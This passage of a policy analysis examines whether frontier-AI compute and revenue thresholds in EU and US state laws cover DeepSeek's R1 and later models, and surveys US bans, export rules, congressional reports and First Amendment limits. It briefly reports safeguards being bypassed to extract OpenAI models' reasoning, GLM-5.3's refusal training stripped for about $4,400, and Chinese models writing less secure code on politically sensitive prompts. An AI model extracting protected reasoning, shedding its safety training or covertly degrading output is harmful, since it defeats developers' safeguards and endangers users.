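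However, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues list the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include parameter count, dataset size, training cost, benchmark results and number of users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a model that the threshold misses. R1, with 671 billion parameters and scores close to o1's, would have been a reasonable candidate. Its reach is harder to assess, because the Act treats 10,000 registered business users as a sign of high impact, and companies can download open weights without registering. The duties for this category began to apply only in August 2025, and the Commission would find it harder to make a Chinese company comply than to designate its model.

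The three American state laws use almost the same definitions. California's SB 53, as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or begun to. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that Biden's revoked executive order used the same threshold.

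A second test classes a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. In California, only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.

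New York adopted this definition only after its legislature had passed a different one in June 2025. The earlier version, which Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) summarises, used a spending threshold instead of a revenue threshold, and applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on the compute for training frontier models. It also counted a model as a frontier model if a developer had distilled it from another frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. V3 cost slightly more than that, but the law would probably still not have covered DeepSeek, even if OpenAI was right that DeepSeek had distilled its models. The OpenAI model would itself have had to exceed 10^26 operations, which very few models had done by then, and DeepSeek would also have had to meet the $100 million threshold.

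New York dropped the cost tests and the distillation clause. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's compute and revenue tests instead. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original law in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley.

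So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it goes further than the other two laws by requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. The audit requirement adds to the duties of companies already covered but does not extend the law to others.

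| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Compute test | Financial test | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26 | None | Outside |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Outside on both tests |
| EU AI Act | In force | Presumption above 10^25 | None required | No presumption, but the Commission could designate it |
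| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26, including reinforcement learning | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Outside |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Outside |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Outside |

None of the three state laws exempts foreign companies, so DeepSeek's location does not keep R1 outside them. New York's applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and its only exceptions are for the state's universities and a public research consortium. Deploying a model means making it available to others to use, modify or copy, so publishing weights that New Yorkers can download should qualify. Illinois forbids a large frontier developer to deploy a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement.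 If R1 had taken 28 times as much compute, DeepSeek would have met the legal definition of a frontier developer, even if a state could not have enforced its law against a company in Hangzhou.

The laws would also do little to hold an American company responsible for DeepSeek's model. California's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". A company that fine-tuned a downloaded Chinese frontier model would probably not qualify, because the Chinese company did most of the training.

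### The test for DeepSeek's newest model

DeepSeek has released several models since R1. The announcements listed on its V3.2 release page (DeepSeek, 2025) include a preview of V4 in April 2026, the finished V4-Pro in August, V4.1-Flash in September and an update, V4.1-Flash-1017, on 17 October. In Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026), the company describes the October update as faster and better on benchmarks than the previous version.

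China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) describes V4.1-Flash as a mixture of experts with 552 billion parameters. By DeepSeek's account, it beat Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests. The total number of parameters is not enough for the 6ND rule, which needs the active parameters and the number of tokens. But the rule can be turned round to find how many tokens DeepSeek would have needed to reach each threshold:

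| Assumed active parameters | Tokens needed for 10^25 | Tokens needed for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 83 trillion | 833 trillion |
| 30 billion | 56 trillion | 556 trillion |
| 60 billion | 28 trillion | 278 trillion |

V3 used 5.5% of its parameters for each token. If V4.1-Flash uses the same share, that is about 30 billion parameters, and DeepSeek would have needed nearly four times V3's data to reach 10^25 operations by pretraining alone, which is possible. To reach 10^26, the American threshold, it would have needed almost 38 times V3's data, which is very unlikely. Compute used for reinforcement learning also counts, and DeepSeek may now use far more of it than it did for R1. But even if it had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, it would still have needed about 280 trillion tokens of pretraining data to reach 10^26.

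The industry trend suggests a similar conclusion. Heim and Koessler report that the training compute of leading models has grown about fourfold a year. If DeepSeek's training compute grew at that rate from R1's 3.6 × 10^24, its models would have passed 10^25 around October 2025 and would pass 10^26 around the middle of 2027. A shortage of chips would delay both dates. By this estimate, DeepSeek's 2026 models are unlikely to reach the American threshold, though V4-Pro or another large model may be ahead of schedule and could reach it.

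DeepSeek's revenue would matter only if one of its models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the available figure is for investment, not revenue. TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* reported in November 2026 that DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan, about $15 billion, in a funding round led by the technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Investment doesn't count towards the $500 million revenue threshold, so DeepSeek could still be a small developer after raising thirty times that amount. But the revenue test includes affiliates, which the laws define as companies under common control. If High-Flyer still meets that definition, its fees for managing other people's money count towards the total.

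A regulator would struggle to settle any of this from outside. Anyone can estimate V3's compute because DeepSeek published the number of parameters and training tokens, but, as Amodei pointed out, nobody else can verify the token count. Checks by the chip provider work only when the provider answers to the regulator, so they don't help with a cluster that DeepSeek runs itself in China.

Self-reporting also has a weakness, because companies may conclude that a rule doesn't cover them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI that left this decision to companies, and very few concluded that they were covered.

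### DeepSeek in the California Report

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to draw up principles for regulating frontier models. Three academics and policy researchers, Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, led the group, which produced the California Report. The final version came out on 17 June 2025, five months after R1, and lists R1 among the frontier models of the time, alongside OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

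Bommasani and colleagues divide the possible thresholds by what they measure:

- the developer, for example its number of employees
- the cost of the model, in money or compute
- the model's abilities or risks, as tests reveal them
- its impact, for example its number of users

They recommend choosing a threshold that fits the purpose of the law. An exemption by head count or revenue makes sense if the aim is to protect start-ups, but a capability test is a better fit for preventing misuse of a dangerous capability. They also recommend considering when each quantity becomes known. A developer can estimate compute before training, but it can test a model only once the model exists and count its users only after release. A duty to handle training data carefully would be pointless if the developer learned only after deployment that the duty applied.

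They consider the first kind of threshold, based on general measures of company size, undesirable because small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, "as demonstrated by the Chinese company DeepSeek". They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are also small by some conventional measures, and that a size threshold could cover a huge company in another industry that was only trying out AI.

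The example is fair for head count, since DeepSeek reportedly had about 150 employees. It is less convincing for money, because DeepSeek had access to hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars. R1 is at least as good a counterexample to compute thresholds, which would have missed it regardless of DeepSeek's size. The report separately argues against relying on compute alone, noting that different kinds of models need very different amounts, that algorithms improve quickly, and that compute doesn't measure how a developer distributes a model or how many people use it.

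SB 53 followed three months later and cites the report in its opening findings, but its central definition excludes a model that the report calls a frontier model. The legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that models from such companies might pose a catastrophic risk in future and require another law.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

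Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different solution in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in June 2025. They argued that frontier regulation should apply to the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, and that coverage should depend on a characteristic of the company as a whole, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development.

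They argue that many risks don't belong to any one model. The risk of someone stealing the weights depends on the company's security, and the risk of an AI system causing harm inside the company before release depends on how the staff use it. A rule tied to one finished model deals awkwardly with these risks. They also argue that a company's total spending is likely to remain a sensible measure when methods change. A developer that shifts its computing from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or from one large model to several smaller ones, may drop below a threshold for single models without becoming less capable, but its research budget will hardly change.

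The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, warns against basing developer thresholds on customary measures that ignore the particular features of the AI industry. That objection mostly doesn't apply to a threshold based on spending on AI research, which would count the experiments and discarded models that the compute laws leave out, but not a supermarket chain's revenue from groceries.

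Whether the definition covered DeepSeek would depend on the threshold the legislature chose. On Interconnects' estimate of the company's yearly costs, a threshold of $100 million would have covered DeepSeek in January 2025, but a threshold of $1 billion would not have. A low threshold would also cover many companies that never get near the frontier, which Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid.

The proposal is also harder to apply to a foreign company than a compute threshold is. DeepSeek published enough for outsiders to estimate V3's compute with simple arithmetic, but estimates of its total spending are much rougher. A regulator can demand an American company's accounts, but it would have to estimate DeepSeek's spending, and DeepSeek could dispute the estimate.

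### How many models will pass the thresholds

R1 passed under the thresholds, but fixed thresholds will cover more and more models as training runs grow. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26. They then forecast the totals for the end of 2028:

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
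|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

They started from the total computing for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This figure is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, and they acknowledge that the weights are subjective. They assumed that 40% of the computing would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training computing among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023.

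The last step assumes that developers will keep dividing their computing as they did before reasoning models. If they put more of it into reinforcement learning on an existing base model, or into running models for customers, there may be fewer large new models than the forecast implies. The data also leave out many less prominent models, which would make the forecast too low. Kumar and Manning note that not every model in their count would fall under the law, because neither the EU nor the United States would apply its rules to a model available only in China. This exception doesn't apply to DeepSeek's models, which are available almost everywhere.

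The forecast counts models, and one company can release several a year, so 81 models above 10^26 might come from 15 or 20 developers. That would still be more than Belfield's five to ten companies. The American threshold now covers only the leading developers, but by then it would cover much of the field. A regulator staffed for a handful of companies would be too small.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The number of new models covered would stay almost level, at a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, which would keep the regulator's work manageable and preserve the idea of a small group of developers. But this threshold would be even worse at covering efficient followers. Since two models had already passed 10^26 by April 2025, it would have been above 10^25,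 and R1 would have fallen below it too. The threshold would keep rising as the leaders trained larger models, so DeepSeek could increase its compute every year without ever reaching it.

### Reasoning models and the case for a first filter

Compute thresholds work best if a model's abilities depend mainly on how much compute its developer used. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining compute. They argued that research linking compute to performance concerned pretraining and that developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. They also argued that fine-tuning used little compute, usually about 1% of the amount used in pretraining and at most about 14% in the language models they knew of. They acknowledged that later training could improve a model as much as multiplying its pretraining compute by 5 to 20 would.

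R1 fits their figures on the amount of compute, since its own training took 5.5% as many GPU hours as V3's pretraining. But the effect was very large, as DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's AIME score fivefold with only 3.8% as many GPU hours as pretraining. Measured by training compute alone, V3-Base and R1-Zero are nearly identical.

The state laws and the AI Act count later training, contrary to Heim and Koessler's advice, but this makes almost no difference for R1, raising the total from about 3.4 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^24 operations. It could matter much more for later models if developers spend as heavily on reinforcement learning as Amodei expected. A threshold based only on pretraining would then miss a large part of the compute, as well as the effects of that later training.

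Taking the most common of several answers raised R1-Zero's AIME score further without more training, but used more compute at the time of use. Bommasani and colleagues count this shift towards compute at the time of use among the reasons not to rely on training compute alone. They also mention distillation, which complicates the accounting because a student model can gain abilities that took enormous compute to produce in the teacher, while the student's developer supplies compute only for the final stage.

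Heim and Koessler reply that compute was meant only as a first filter, not to settle whether a model is dangerous. Tests of capability and estimates of risk are better measures of danger, but they are expensive and come late. A compute threshold only has to trigger an examination, after which the regulator can exempt harmless models from the heavier requirements. Bommasani and colleagues similarly conclude that compute may work best as a cheap first screen.

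The reply is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, since a later examination can correct that mistake. It is a weaker answer to R1, because a model the filter misses is never examined unless the law provides another way to cover it. The AI Act does, through designation and the scientific panel, so in Europe the compute threshold is a first filter. In California, New York and Illinois, compute sets the boundary of the law, so a developer that stays below 10^26 has no duties under these laws, however capable its model is.

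A threshold of 3 × 10^24 would have covered R1 in January 2025, but it would also have covered many weaker models. It would have included all of the roughly 30 models above 10^25 and an unknown number in between. As algorithms improved, regulators would have to lower the threshold again every year or so. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this pressure, but they also note that cheaper computing brings more small developers above any fixed threshold, which gives regulators a reason to raise it.

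There is also an argument for leaving R1 out, which is that a law about new dangers can reasonably focus on the models where they first appear. By the time DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, o1 had been in public use for months without a catastrophe. This argument is weaker when the leader restricts access to a dangerous capability and a follower then publishes it, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Most people can then first use the capability through the follower's release, and a compute threshold is a poor guide to whether that release needs examining.

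SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department can only recommend changes to the legislature, and its instructions are to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on the frontier. It could therefore recommend either raising or lowering the threshold.

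## How American legislators and agencies responded

DeepSeek had no duties under American frontier AI laws, and American officials could not inspect the company in Hangzhou. They focused instead on the people and companies they could regulate, including public employees, government suppliers, American companies that use Chinese models, and companies that sell chips. By December 2026 the federal government had banned DeepSeek's products from its own systems, and members of Congress had proposed wider bans and sanctions. None of the measures in force required DeepSeek to test a model before releasing it.

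### Bans on government use

Governor Greg Abbott of Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, and the governors of New York and Virginia did the same in February. The US Navy had already told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, and NASA had blocked it.

These orders apply to public employees. They work well against DeepSeek's app, which sends conversations to servers in China, but have little effect on published weights. A company in Texas could still download R1, run it on its own servers and sell a service based on it without sending any customer's messages to China.

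In February 2025 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. It would give the White House budget office 60 days to write rules for removing DeepSeek from federal devices, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025, but in that December's defence authorisation act it required the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High-Flyer, from its systems.

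The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then extended the ban to civilian agencies without waiting for Congress. It used a 2018 federal supply chain security law that lets the government exclude a supplier it considers a risk. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order is dated 24 July 2026, but the government did not publish it until 20 October. The order requires agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove their products. National security systems are exempt, and agencies can request exceptions. According to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026), the government's reason was the risk to sensitive information.

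The order goes further than the early state bans because it also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". An American company that builds a product on R1 can therefore lose its federal customers, even if it runs the model in the United States and has never dealt with DeepSeek. The phrase may also cover the Llama models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. However, an agency can apply the rule only if it knows which model a product uses, and suppliers do not always disclose this.

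Homeland Security's ban did not interrupt DeepSeek's work. Chen (2026) noted in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies* that news of the ban came a couple of days after the company released its latest model.

The DHS order named only DeepSeek, so agencies could switch to a model from Alibaba or Moonshot and still comply. The No Adversarial AI Act, which John Moolenaar and colleagues from both parties introduced in June 2025, would close that gap. The government would keep a list of AI products from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and agencies could not use them without an exemption. In the House Select Committee on China's statement *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (19 October 2026), Moolenaar praised the order and described what his bill would add "if passed", so Congress had not yet passed it.

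### The committee report of April 2025

Moolenaar's committee had made the case for such bans in a report on DeepSeek in April 2025. It had four main findings:

1. DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the US government lists as a Chinese military company. The committee cited DeepSeek's privacy policy and the security firm Feroot, which had found links to China Mobile in the code of the login page.
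2. DeepSeek covertly changes its answers to match Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. The committee cited reports that the chatbot altered or suppressed answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases.
3. DeepSeek very probably used unlawful distillation to build its model. The evidence came from American AI companies, including a letter from OpenAI.
4. DeepSeek's model appears to depend on Nvidia chips, including tens of thousands of types that the United States restricts. The committee relied on SemiAnalysis's estimate of at least 60,000 chips.

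The main point of the first finding is well supported, since DeepSeek's own policy said it stored data in China. The evidence about China Mobile is weaker. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* quotes the committee's admission that the extent of data transmission "remains unconfirmed", and notes that many American social media apps also contain user-tracking tools.

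This finding also concerns only the app and the website. As Gizmodo noted, anyone can run R1 on American servers. DeepSeek's app censors some answers before users see them, but the model also learned some censorship in training. Users who have the weights can try to train it out. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government considers sensitive.

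The most specific claim about R1's reasoning came from OpenAI, which wrote in its letter that DeepSeek employees had bypassed safeguards in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning, and had also used the models to grade answers and filter training data. If true, this would explain how DeepSeek could have copied reasoning that o1 did not show to ordinary users. But OpenAI was a competitor, and the committee published its account without the supporting records. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the committee's claims "groundless", according to The Washington Times (2025).

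The committee's estimate of 60,000 chips makes the evidence of smuggling look stronger than it was. Even if the estimate is right, only 10,000 of the chips, the H100s, were of a type that Nvidia could never legally sell to China.

The recommendations followed from the fourth finding more than from the others. The committee wanted more money for the export control office at the Commerce Department, a ban on H20 sales, rewards for people who report smuggling, and chips that can verify their own location. It also wanted the federal government to stop buying and using Chinese models. Finally, it proposed new security standards that would require DeepSeek's American competitors to protect their frontier models from theft and distillation.

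Two of the committee's ideas would have addressed foreign models more directly. It asked the Commerce Department to describe dangerous models by what they can do, such as helping to create weapons, as well as by training compute. It also proposed controls on remote access to any model trained on American chips. Under that proposal, American rules would cover R1 because DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia hardware. But controls on remote access have little effect when people can download the model and run it themselves.

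The committee did not expect these measures to be enough. It told the government to prepare for "strategic surprise" by tracking Chinese laboratories and including advanced AI in its military planning.

### Import bans and sanctions

Nine days after R1's release, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, proposed a much broader measure, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would prohibit imports of AI technology or intellectual property from China, exports of American AI technology to China, and American investment in Chinese AI. A person who broke the import ban could face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and a company could be fined up to $100 million.

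The bill did not mention DeepSeek's weights, but downloading them could well count as importing Chinese technology. The bill's penalties would then apply to an American student who copied R1 to a laptop, while DeepSeek, which had published the weights, would lose only its American users. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported that the United States was restricting Chinese models by means other than a blanket ban, so the bill had not become law by October 2026.

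Distillation gave Congress a reason to punish foreign developers directly. According to Pixelmind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*, Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) would direct the government to identify and sanction foreign companies that copy American models through improper queries or espionage. The House was considering the bill in the spring of 2026.

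Sanctions could hurt DeepSeek by cutting it off from American suppliers, customers and banks. But H.R. 8283 would punish a company for how it acquired a capability, so it would not apply to a developer that trained an equally dangerous model entirely by itself. The government would also have to prove that distillation occurred, or at least be confident that it did, and the public evidence of distillation in R1's case is thin.

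The White House memorandum of April 2026 accused Chinese companies of distillation, but according to IAPS's *Scaling Securely*, another memo by the institute concluded that both the memorandum and H.R. 8283 left gaps. By mid-October the executive branch had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation or put any company on the Entity List for it, according to Zhou. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export controlled goods without a licence.

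American companies meanwhile defended themselves. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic introduced a feature that prevents users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning.

Z.ai's record suggests that putting DeepSeek on the Entity List would not have stopped its releases. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China said that Z.ai was already on the list but had still built GLM-5.3 and published its weights. A listing makes chips and other supplies harder to get, but it does not control what a developer does with a model it has already trained.

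### Chip export rules after R1

The committee's request for a ban on H20 sales came after the government had acted. On 9 April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed this on 15 April and said it expected to lose about $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. It had designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rules. The chip is much slower at arithmetic than an H100, but it has plenty of fast memory, which makes it useful for running reasoning models that produce long answers.

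This restriction lasted three months. In July Nvidia said the US government had assured it of licences, and in August the company agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. The Trump administration argued that it was better for Chinese developers to depend on American chips than to switch to Huawei's. The Chinese government wanted them to switch, and discouraged companies from buying the H20.

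In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department dropped its presumption against such licences and began to consider applications case by case. The H200 has as much computing power as an H100 and more memory. A year after R1, a Chinese company could therefore apply to buy a better chip than any that DeepSeek had said it used for R1. The United States still barred sales of Blackwell chips to China, though several Chinese developers appear to have obtained them.

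A week before R1's release, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip sales to most of the world and required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It was the only American export rule on model weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule would not have affected R1, because it exempted published weights.

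*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help at the right chokepoints, although developers lose control of their models when they publish the weights. Chips are the obvious chokepoint because China still needs foreign ones. Chip controls bind Nvidia and its distributors, and affect how many large models DeepSeek can train and how many customers it can serve. They don't affect the copies of R1 that people already have.

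### Chinese models in American products

By 2026 Congress was more worried about Chinese models inside American-branded products than about DeepSeek's app. In April Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, opened a joint investigation. According to the committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), they began by writing to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and Airbnb, which had said publicly that it preferred Alibaba's Qwen to American alternatives because it was "fast and cheap". In July they also wrote to the food delivery company DoorDash. All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff.

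Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describe how the companies used the models:

| Company | Chinese model | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Qwen, on servers in the United States | An assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts; summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
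| Anysphere | A base model from Moonshot | The starting point for Composer 2, the company's flagship model |
| DoorDash | 25 model families | Uses that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving |

Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers and had no commercial agreements with them, so a regulator looking for payments to China would find none. DoorDash's 25 model families imply at least $125,000 in computing costs, but none of that money went to the companies that trained the models. The committees also accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, the first complaint against DeepSeek.

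Anysphere's case shows how hard it can be to tell which model a product is built on. Customers bought its Composer 2 as an American product, and the public learned that the base model was Chinese only when an independent developer recognised it. Bot Mutiny, whose account covers only about the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, found no allegation in those pages that any of the three companies had broken a law.

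The joint report appeared on 20 November 2026 and has five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading website for open models over the previous year.
2. Companies choose them for their low cost, near-frontier performance and ease of customisation, and the United States has no competitive alternative. In the latest independent ranking the committees had seen, the best American open-weight model was in tenth place, behind six Chinese ones.
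3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. American companies also sell training data to Chinese laboratories, reportedly for about $500 million a year.
4. China publishes weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on its models, supports this with state policy and money, and has begun to charge for it.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave.

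The first two findings have the best support, because they rest partly on what the companies disclosed. Downloads are still a rough measure, since a company may download a model many times and never use it, or download it once and serve millions of people. In their April letter to Anysphere, the chairmen had cited a more dramatic reported increase in Chinese models' share of global AI workloads, from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later. These numbers resemble those in a study of OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. If they came from that study, they describe only that service's customers.

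The third finding is one position in a dispute over how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress. The fourth combines evidence of Chinese policy with a guess about its effects. The chairmen quoted a State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quoted researchers at a state academy who described cheap exports that would bind users to Chinese technology. New licences also require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. But a company that has downloaded a model can keep using that version even if the developer charges for the next one. DoorDash expected to need up to six months to replace one model that it had built into a larger system, but said it could replace most of the others almost immediately. This shows some dependence, but less than the comparison with telecommunications equipment implies.

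The chairmen relied heavily on the comparison with Huawei and ZTE equipment. Small American phone companies had bought it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argued that an AI model is harder to trace than equipment because people can adapt it, rename it and pass it on in other products.

For the fifth finding, the committees cited researchers who had found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. They also cited GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits. The most important detail for regulation may be that removing that model's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Even if an American law had made Z.ai train the model to refuse dangerous requests, anyone with the weights and a few thousand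 dollars could have undone most of that training.

Chinese military buyers use some of the same model families as American companies. According to IANS, the People's Liberation Army required DeepSeek in July when it sought bids for a cyber operations training centre. This is evidence that the model is useful to the army, but not that American users of the model are helping the army, since they pay nothing for it and the army can download the weights like anyone else.

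### What the joint report recommended

The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, and Bot Mutiny list the main ones:

- Build an American open-weight AI initiative.
- Create a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.
- Bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers.
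- Bar them from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.
- Test Chinese models systematically.

The chairmen did not propose to ban ordinary companies from using Chinese models. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they had already conceded that American firms had practical reasons to choose these models, including avoiding reliance on a few proprietary suppliers. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees also examined whether American policy forces companies to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

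Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, told Smalley that companies and utilities would always ignore security to save money. If he is right, a bill of materials will change little outside government, because buyers will choose the cheaper model even after reading it. It would still help agencies apply the DHS order by showing which products contain DeepSeek's models.

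Other members of Congress also wanted to compete with Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September on legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. This approach may reduce the use of Chinese models and dependence on China, but it further weakens control over access by adding downloadable models that their developers can't withdraw.

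The recommendation on testing would have the government do the testing that frontier laws usually assign to developers. CAISI already tests Chinese models without their developers' permission, which it can do because the weights are published. But it can start only after publication, when it can warn users about a bad result but can no longer prevent the release.

### The First Amendment objection

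A general ban on Chinese model weights would have to stop Americans from downloading, hosting or sharing them, and the First Amendment restricts the government's power to stop people from publishing and receiving information. The question of a ban became urgent in July 2026. According to Masnick (2026), who edits the technology blog Techdirt, the Trump administration had considered banning or limiting open-weight models, and most of the AI industry opposed the idea in an open letter that Nvidia organised. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. Anthropic did not sign, though it said it opposed a ban. Nvidia had a commercial reason to object because it sells chips used to run downloaded models.

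Lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled. Those who think weights are speech can cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about posting encryption software on a website. A federal appeals court held in that case that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because nobody can read V3's 671 billion parameters as a programmer reads code, and most people download them to run the model. But researchers also publish and study weights to learn how models work, and DePue's discovery of chip traces in them depended on that.

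DeepSeek probably could not bring a First Amendment challenge itself, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights, but its American users could. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The decision protected Americans who wanted to receive the material, whoever had sent it.

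The government's best precedent for banning DeepSeek is the TikTok case, which the Supreme Court decided three days before R1's release. The Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. It accepted the government's concern that China could collect data on 170 million American users. This reasoning would support a ban on DeepSeek's app, which also sends data to China. It would give much less support to a ban on model weights that Americans run on American servers, so the government would need another justification for that, such as the danger of cyberattacks.

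Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court promptly to prevent a showing, and prove that the law did not protect the film. Under similar rules, a regulator could still block a dangerous release of weights, but it would need evidence about the particular model and could not rely on the developer's nationality.

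Reason's *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026) makes a broader libertarian objection, describing a coalition of foreign policy hawks and safety activists that wants to stop companies from running open-weight models on their own computers. In their November report, the chairmen asked for less than that, at least for companies outside government contracting and critical infrastructure.

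Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether the government could implement a ban on open-weight models. It could order American websites to remove the files and American cloud companies to stop offering the models, and most would comply. This would make Chinese models much less convenient for businesses, but it would do little about copies on private computers or foreign websites. The people most likely to keep using those copies include the criminals that a safety rule is meant to stop.

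Bans on government use largely avoid these problems, because the government can choose what it buys and can inspect its own computers. That may be one reason they became law while broader bans did not.

### Looking for a duty on DeepSeek

The measures differ in whom they bind and how far they had got:

| Measure | Who must act | Last reported status |
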